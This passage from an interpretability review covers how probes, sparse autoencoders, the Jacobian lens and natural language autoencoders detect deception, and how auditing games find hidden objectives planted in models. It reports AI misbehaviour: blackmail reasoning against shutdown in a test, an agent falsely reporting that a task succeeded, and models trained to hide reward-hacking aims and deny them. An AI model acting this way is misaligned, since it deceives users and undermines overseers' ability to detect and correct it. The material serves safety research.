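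These results are impressive, but the probe is not accurate enough to be the only monitor. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work in which similar probes flagged fiction and role-play.

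Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUC was 0.689. When the model was explicitly told to convince someone of a falsehood, the probe scored 0.984. On a set of lies told under pressure, from the MASK benchmark, it scored 0.374, worse than guessing. They also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

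Matching the instructions to the type of deception helped. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on the pressure set from 0.374 to 0.697. When the researchers picked the best instruction for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, but instructions for a real monitor can't be picked that way. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721.

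They also trained probes directly on examples from each set, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So a weighted sum could easily separate almost every kind of lie once the probe had been trained on lies of that kind. The model may represent different kinds of deception along different directions, or each set may have some incidental feature, perhaps in its prompts, that distinguishes the lies.

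*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect AUC. The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, at about 73 tokens against 43. A control that padded the honest prompts gave mixed results across model families, and *Rift* describes the evidence as strongest for transfer between languages. That transfer is less surprising if the probe is detecting the instruction to lie, which means the same thing in any language. The result doesn't tell us much about models that lie without being told to.

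Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, come closer to that situation. They gave nine AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures such as a broken tool or a limited number of searches. They trained separate probes to detect false claims, omission of known facts and evasive wording. Real examples of omission and evasion were scarce, so they added dialogues written by Gemini 3.8 Flash at their request. A probe trained on these dialogues may be better at detecting evasion as Gemini portrays it than evasion by real agents.

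The researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probes read that model's activations rather than the agents' own. A transcript may include both a failed command and the claim that it succeeded, and GLM could detect the contradiction from the text alone. Such probes might help one model detect another's false reports, but they can't show how the deceiving model represents its deception.

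Finally, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that a direction can detect deception without being able to change it. This is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the failed steering in the Secret Agenda game, since a latent could detect lies well even if steering with it doesn't prevent them.

### When an ordinary probe beats the dictionary

If a linear probe finds information that no latent seems to capture, nonlinear storage can't explain the failure, so the dictionary must have either omitted the information or split it across many latents. Running a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation can help tell which happened. The information is missing from the reconstruction if this probe fails, and split across many latents if the probe succeeds but no small group of latents does.

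*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared ordinary linear probes with SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap.

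A probe on the reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one on the real activations. So the SAEs had both fragmented the concept and omitted part of it. The team had hoped that latents would generalise better than an ordinary probe, because they might pick out the real concept and ignore accidental features of the training examples. After finding the opposite, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

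*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, is much broader, with over 100 classification tasks. It focuses on difficult conditions where a ready-made list of concepts should help, such as very few examples, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on some tasks. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the most promising method for each task gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary methods alone.

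Neither study tested whether a model was lying, and harmful intent in a user's request is a property of text that the model reads, so the results do not show that these dictionaries are useless for finding deception. The comparison also favours probes because it supplies labelled examples of the target concept, whereas the main attraction of a dictionary is that it might reveal something nobody thought to label. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that a model does not represent a concept if its dictionary has no good latent for it. If a concept as broad and important as harmful intent has no adequate latent of its own, the lack of a good deception latent is very weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

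### Finding real deception to test on

Testing probes or latents requires cases that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently call strategic deception.

A model may produce deceptive output out of habit, without planning to deceive. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor checked its summaries for mentions of nationality. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and it learned to describe other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. They think it had probably acquired a habit of harsher wording and had no representation of the monitor, though it might have been planning to conceal its bias. Hoffend's model may be similar. In 2,250 further responses, it followed stated preferences about 80%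 of the time, whether they came from the automated scorers it had learned to exploit, from peer reviewers or from general readers. This is consistent with a learned habit, although following a stated preference is a rather indirect test of strategy.

Role-play is even harder to rule out. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a thriller. When Smith and colleagues asked the model to guess the job of someone who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

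A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept saying so even when questioned. They think its belief about its identity had probably changed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters when the researchers told it to stop role-playing.

These ambiguities affect the benchmarks used to test probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several sets of lies from one of them, Liars' Bench. In one set, a model knows the user's gender but is told to keep it secret, and its answer counts as a lie if it denies knowing. In another, the model gives a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology or computer security after the prompt makes the potential for harm clear. On an earlier version of the second set, Smith and colleagues found that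 Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong answer letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is closer to an awkward refusal than to deception.

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning avoid some of this, because a model may write that it intends to lie. In the Secret Agenda game, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that claiming to be a Liberal was the safest approach. But with this method, deception is labelled honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector that does well on these labels might have learned only to recognise written scheming, which a person could find by reading.

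An agent's actions may be better evidence of deception than its words. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to forward an email with a return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the attachment's original filename, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The record of its actions leaves little doubt that the report was false and that the agent had the information to know this. Zhang and colleagues still label only the behaviour and make no claim about the agent's intent.

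Participants at a workshop run by the research organisation FAR.AI proposed about 30 ways to test lie detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, their favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which can question the model, tries to catch it. The first team knows what it trained the model to do, so it can check the second team's answer, but it doesn't necessarily know how the model does it. Smith and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, and that a model trained to deceive may have learned a reflex.

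## Other ways of reading the same activations

To show that a dictionary has missed something, researchers need a second method that finds it in the same model. Linear probes work only for concepts someone has thought to label, but two newer methods from Anthropic need no labels. One turns an activation into a list of words, and the other into a few paragraphs of English. Researchers can also examine the model's individual neurons, which dictionaries were supposed to replace.

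All of these methods make mistakes of their own, so a disagreement with a dictionary isn't automatically the dictionary's fault.

### The Jacobian lens

A transformer's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix, W_U, to score every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this step to an earlier activation, skipping the layers in between. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, because the model represents the same thing differently from layer to layer.

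Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly. They average the table over 1,000 prompts, and over all pairs of tokens in which the second is the same as the first or comes after it:

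J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

The averaging matters because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends on both what the activation means and how the model is using it there. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 on every prompt and raises "eight" by 0.6, but only on the one prompt in three that asks about legs. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so the lens ranks "spider" above "eight". The list therefore shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, which may not be what it is about to say.

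The calculation gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction v at each layer. The *J-space* is the set of activations that a few of these directions can build:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

Strengths cannot be negative, and k is usually at most 25. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction. The J-space is in effect a ready-made sparse dictionary with a label for every latent, but it has no latents for concepts that lack a one-token name.

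### Reasoning steps that the model does not write down

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unstated middle step with another of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

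The same kind of swap works on a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of that second line, the lens already listed "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

A direction outside the J-space might work just as well, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also represented each middle step without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, subtracted the average over all the concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the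 remainder but held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values, the answer changed on 6%. So most of the remainder's effect seems to have come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

They then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet also did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising and decoding a simple cipher. But it judged whether a review was positive, picked answers out of a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, suppression did much less harm when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then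 contained the steps that would otherwise have been in the J-space.

### Most of the model lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of activation variance at every layer. Its content is recognisable only from about a third of the way through the model, and about 25 word directions are typically active at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the share of SAE latents that point mainly along a few word directions. After they excluded latents that only push the model to write a particular next token, this share peaked at about 15%. Many of the remaining latents track things like page ranges in citations or the variable in a loop.

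The model does much of its processing outside the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Line breaking gives an even clearer contrast. When Sonnet continued text of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens listed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, dictionary latents had tracked the character count during ordinary line breaking, a computation that anyone relying only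 on the lens would have missed.

In these tests, the steps the model reasoned with were sparse combinations of directions, and most of them had names. This counts against the suspicion that multi-step reasoning is too distributed for sparse methods. But the test is somewhat one-sided, because the lens can find only steps stored this way. About 30% of the swaps failed even in the larger models, and some of the missing steps may be stored differently.

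The results also don't guarantee that an SAE will capture the same steps. An SAE's loss depends on how much variance it explains, and the part of the activation that mattered most for these questions contributes very little variance. In principle, a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and leave the whole J-space in its reconstruction error. Real SAEs evidently capture some of the J-space, since some of their latents line up with word directions.

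### What surfaced in a blackmail test

The lens has also revealed strategic content. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. As the model read the emails about the affair, before it had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first piece of "blackmail". When the model read the announcement of the shutdown, the lens listed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early on, which suggests the model recognised the situation as artificial.

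To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In the great majority of runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

Removing the direction for "fake" doesn't fully isolate unspoken recognition, because it also makes the word harder to write. A model that never writes "this is a test" may then reason as if the situation were real. In about 52 of the original runs, the model never mentioned a test, and it attempted no blackmail in those either. At the rate seen after the removal, we would expect about four attempts. So the unspoken recognition probably mattered, although 52 runs over six prompts is a small sample.

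A strategy the model has practised until it is automatic might not show up in the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues make this point, and they don't claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through it. Line breaking shows that a fairly intricate calculation can bypass the J-space.

### One token at a time, and two outside tests

The restriction to single tokens is a serious limitation. The lens shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. Like a list of active latents, a list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate.

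As a partial remedy, the same researchers built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations at the ends of passages that lead up to it, then adjusted the average to distinguish it from those of the other words. The template lens recovered concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, whereas the original lens got much worse as words got longer. But it sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

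An outside reviewer invited by Anthropic found the evidence for some kind of working memory strong, and considered the lens a rough approximation to it. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 prompts. They also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. The reviewer rated the lens about as useful as SAEs, and better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

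A small independent replication on GPT-2 failed. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is limited evidence against the lens, because it is also worse at predicting the next token through most of Sonnet 4.5, where it is much better at finding intermediate steps. The replication also found it worse at predicting later tokens, which is stronger evidence against it. However, the larger of the two GPT-2 models has only 355 million parameters and probably does little multi-step reasoning. The replication is a reason to doubt that the lens works on every model, but it doesn't invalidate the results of interventions on large ones.

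### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the restriction to single words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same goal as an SAE, to rebuild an activation from a description of it, but the description is ordinary text:

activation h → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → ĥ

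loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a second copy cut off at the layer under study, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate.

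Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write what a language model would probably be keeping track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

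In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that let the reconstructor match the original activation most closely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. This stage raised the explained variance to between 60% and 80%. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that they became more informative as reconstruction improved.

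An NLA doesn't assume that features are directions or that only a few are active, so it could in principle read information that the model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs and linear probes may miss. This ability would make it well suited to studying what dictionary learning misses, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise it only as a possibility.

The researchers did show that the descriptions can be connected to what the model does. For the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's descriptions of the newline mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the newline. About half the time the model used the new rhyme, with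 lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though some of the results were garbled.

A second edit is better evidence because it didn't name the new output. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, which made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. However, the model's behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

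### An audit with and without the descriptions

The most direct comparison of NLAs and SAEs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. The model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

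An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model with different sets of tools: conversation, an SAE, an NLA, and a search of the training data. The agent succeeded only if its report showed that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just that the model had those habits.

Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the added chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward model bias. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them. The NLA helped much less with finding additional habits. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, it found the answer almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing.

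This result appears to match the thesis's prediction that a dictionary will find the pieces of a strategy and miss the strategy itself, but different training data would fix the miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text, without the documents about the invented study. They cite earlier experiments in which agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data had included those documents.

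The NLA also had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. The researchers think NLA training brought out this knowledge. This makes it hard to tell how much of a description comes from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights. An auditor may not mind as long as the finding is correct, but the comparison is a poor test of what the activation contains.

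The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models.

### When a description goes beyond the activation

A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can more easily produce details that the activation doesn't support than an SAE or a probe, which applies simple operations to the activation. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 wrongly listed the annals of a particular dynasty as a source that the text mentioned. The descriptions of the carrot couplet quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

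Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Most false claims were still related to the text. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

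A claim about what the model is thinking is much harder to check than a claim about the text. If the verbalizer describes the model as suspecting a test, it may have read this in the activation or inferred it from other information there, as an attentive reader of the conversation might. The finding about themes is only partly reassuring, because "this looks like a test" is a theme the verbalizer could easily guess.

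The researchers also worried that the two halves of the NLA might develop a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a secret trigger might be unable to name that trigger, even though a mechanistic method could detect it. Reading every token also becomes impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. A long agent transcript can easily exceed that length.

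### Back to individual neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because neurons looked unreadable. If most neurons turned out to have one clear meaning, researchers would have less need of a learned dictionary for the MLP layers. Some processing that looks distributed might then be an artifact of the dictionary splitting up something simple in the model. The Sokoban network is a small example, since its channels were already readable and the SAE's latents did slightly worse.

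The evidence from language models is mixed. In the comparison with sparsified MLPs, many transcoder latents corresponded closely to single neurons, but most of the SAE latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled had no well-matched neuron. These findings are compatible because a transcoder replaces one layer of neurons, whereas a feature in the residual stream can easily come from many neurons in several layers.

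Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues add evidence from Sonnet 4.5's weights. For each MLP neuron, they looked for the closest match to its weights among the lens's word directions and an equal number of neuron directions from the adjacent layer. In early layers, a word direction was the closest match for about 15% of neurons. In the layers where the J-space has content, this rose to 60–65%. Many neurons therefore do seem to be involved with concepts that have names.

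The closest match may still be weak. With so many overlapping directions in the residual stream, a neuron will resemble some of them by accident, and the comparison doesn't show whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated. MLP layers amplify word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they amplify the output directions of single neurons in the previous layer hardly more than random ones. If neurons were the units in which layers communicate, we would expect the next layer to respond to them more strongly.

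How readable neurons seem also depends on the text used to study them. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe, which responds to Korean and HTTP requests among other things, would seem much easier to interpret in a dataset with neither. A neuron that seems to have one meaning on ordinary web pages may have another in an AI agent's transcripts. A neuron's label may also no longer fit after the model is trained further.

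Superposition would remain in the residual stream, which has no neurons, even if the neurons elsewhere in the model were perfectly readable. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so if the model gives every token a separate direction, some of those directions must overlap. Readable neurons would mainly change where researchers look, letting them check whether a computation that takes fifty latents to describe involves only a handful of neurons.

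### The same cases with different tools

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lens, an NLA and an SAE on 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The same investigating agent judged each claim with one of the tools, and another model scored its answer and evidence out of ten. The agent did modestly better with the lens than with the SAE on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. The scoring favours the NLA because the answers treated as correct came from an earlier study that used NLAs.

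One of the other two transcripts is the best case of an NLA finding something the lens did not. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA described the user as Russian even before the word "vodka", while the lens listed no Russian words that early. The NLA's description was probably correct, because the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language.

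SAEs and the other tools also often agree. Active SAE latents generally supported the NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were more specific. In another transcript, a calculator tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph built from SAE features confirmed this. It also showed that the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's, which the NLA could not reveal.

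The clearest disagreements have different causes:

| What the model represents | SAE or other sparse dictionary | Other method | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| That its habits exploit known flaws in reward models | Latents for single habits only | NLA descriptions name the flaws | The SAE's training text lacked the relevant documents |
| That a text is fabricated | A latent whose top passages look like ordinary science | The lens reads the latent's direction as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" | The usual way of labelling hid the latent's meaning |
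| The length of a line while breaking text | Latents that track the count | The lens lists no numbers | The count stays outside the J-space until someone asks for it |

The second case comes from applying the lens to an SAE latent instead of an activation. The latent fires most strongly on passages about neutron capture, graph algorithms and the expansion of the universe, so a person would probably label it "technical writing". But some of those passages are hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The latent also fires on the blackmail test, and when the researchers suppressed it, the number of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. The dictionary had captured the model's suspicion, but this wasn't apparent from the top-activating passages that researchers normally use to label a latent.

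None of these disagreements clearly shows a structural miss. A convincing case would need an NLA to find a plan or deception that an SAE still could not capture after training on suitable text. It would also need an intervention to confirm that the model was using that plan or deception.

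## Audits of models with behaviours planted in them

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the tools missed something, because nobody knows what the model contains. Researchers avoid this problem by training a behaviour or goal into a model, giving the model to auditors who haven't been told what was planted, and checking the auditors' answers against it. This is called an auditing game, and it lets researchers count what the auditors miss as well as what they find.

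The two main studies of this kind had conflicting results for SAEs. In 2025, both of the human teams that had SAEs found the hidden aim. In a much larger 2026 test with an AI agent as the auditor, SAEs hardly helped. The studies differ in so many ways that one can learn little about dictionaries from the conflict without looking at how the auditors used them.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later investigated with natural language autoencoders. Its planted aim was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew users wouldn't like the result.

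The model read the synthetic documents about invented reward model biases in a stage that imitated extra pretraining. It then learned to act on most of those biases by imitating examples and through reinforcement learning. As a check, the researchers left five biases out of this second stage. The model acted on those too, although it had only read about them, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of separate habits. The documents also said that reward models give very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, which gave a model seeking high scores a reason to deny having such flaws. Further training reinforced the denial.

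Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Two could use SAEs and quickly found latents related to reward model biases, which led them to the aim. A third had no SAEs but could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions. It succeeded by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team wrote the start of a fake private scratchpad in which the model was about to remind itself what not to mention. The fourth team could only talk to the model through the ordinary interface and failed.

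Since a team without SAEs also succeeded, the game doesn't show how much the SAEs added, and four teams are too few to separate the tools from the skill of the people using them. Marks and colleagues afterwards compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer. Reading SAE latents and analysing the training data worked best, though a keyword search helps only someone who already has a keyword in mind. Two ways of getting the model to write as somebody other than the assistant also sometimes worked. When the model wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour.

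The synthetic documents made the two best techniques easier. They state the biases explicitly, so a search can find them, and the SAE was trained on these documents, which made it more likely to devote latents to the biases. Lindsey and colleagues later found, in the same model, that latents for the biases were active in all of the assistant's responses, whatever the topic, so an auditor could have seen them in almost any conversation.

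### The same aim with other auditors and another dictionary

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaces them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so these rates may overstate its ability. Even so, 13% is far below the human teams' success rate of three out of four, which suggests that an agent can miss much of the benefit that a person would get from a tool.

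In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed the dictionary instead. They planted the same aim in Llama 3.3 70B and analysed the model with an SAE that had never trained on the synthetic documents. For each latent, they summed its activation on the marker that opens the assistant's turn across all prompts from one stage of the model's training, then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

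One of these latents fires when the model acts on a bias. It is active when the model puts a country's population in brackets, adds needless decimal places, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It also fires on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the invented Oxford study. So a single latent in an off-the-shelf SAE seems to connect habits that have nothing in common except the planted aim. In the original Llama, however, the same latent fires mainly on chemistry terms and other technical content, with some text about machine learning, and that is what an ordinary label would describe. The researchers recognised it because they already knew the biases, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't. (This is also the Llama model in which Hoffend found latents that separate concealment from confession.)

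### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Auditing one model with one planted aim is a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. The behaviours include flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Every model plays a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

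The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training gave a model evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter training also gave it confessions to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

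The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged that at least one was right. Each configuration had 896 attempts, 16 on each target.

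| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three, without the batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. None of the three best tools uses the target's internals.

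SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Their one clear success was on a model that opposes AI regulation, which had been trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias showed. If the SAE made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear by chance in slightly under one comparison in a hundred, so one such gap among the 56 models could be due to chance. But the agent did follow the latents to the answer, so the effect is probably real. However, this model was among the 12 on which the researchers tuned their tools, and other tools did better on it. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer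 questions about activations, succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the batch tools succeeded in 15.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stricter secrecy training. On the easiest type of model, the five tools that read or change the model's internals raised success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, success with these tools was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than with chat alone.

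This result surprised a commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement, who had expected secrecy training to hurt conversational tools more than internal ones because it only teaches a model what not to say. The commenter took the result as meaningful evidence against this use of interpretability. Someone replied that this was fair for today's methods but not for the whole class. The reply seems right about dictionaries, because *AuditBench* tried only one way of using one SAE. Part of the drop may also come from the agent having to confirm any lead by talking to the model.

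AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is one to find. Anthropic included harmless models in a blind game in January 2026. A human auditor working with an automated agent examined five models, picked out all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two harmless models. However, the game was only a basic test, because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide.

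### What the SAE tool showed the agent

AuditBench gave its agent only filtered output from the dictionary. It ran each target on 50 generic prompts, recorded the activations at layer 50, and passed them to an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the unmodified Llama. At each token it kept the 50 most active latents, with Goodfire's labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discarded labels about syntax and other low-level details and scored how well the remaining labels at each token fitted a common theme. AuditBench dropped tokens that scored below 0.4 as probable noise. The agent could not request results for any other text.

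A miss can therefore come from any of these steps. One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find it, but nothing in a generic prompt relates to Anthropic's researchers, so there may have been nothing for a dictionary to capture. If so, this is not one of the four kinds of miss, because the tool was applied to the wrong text.

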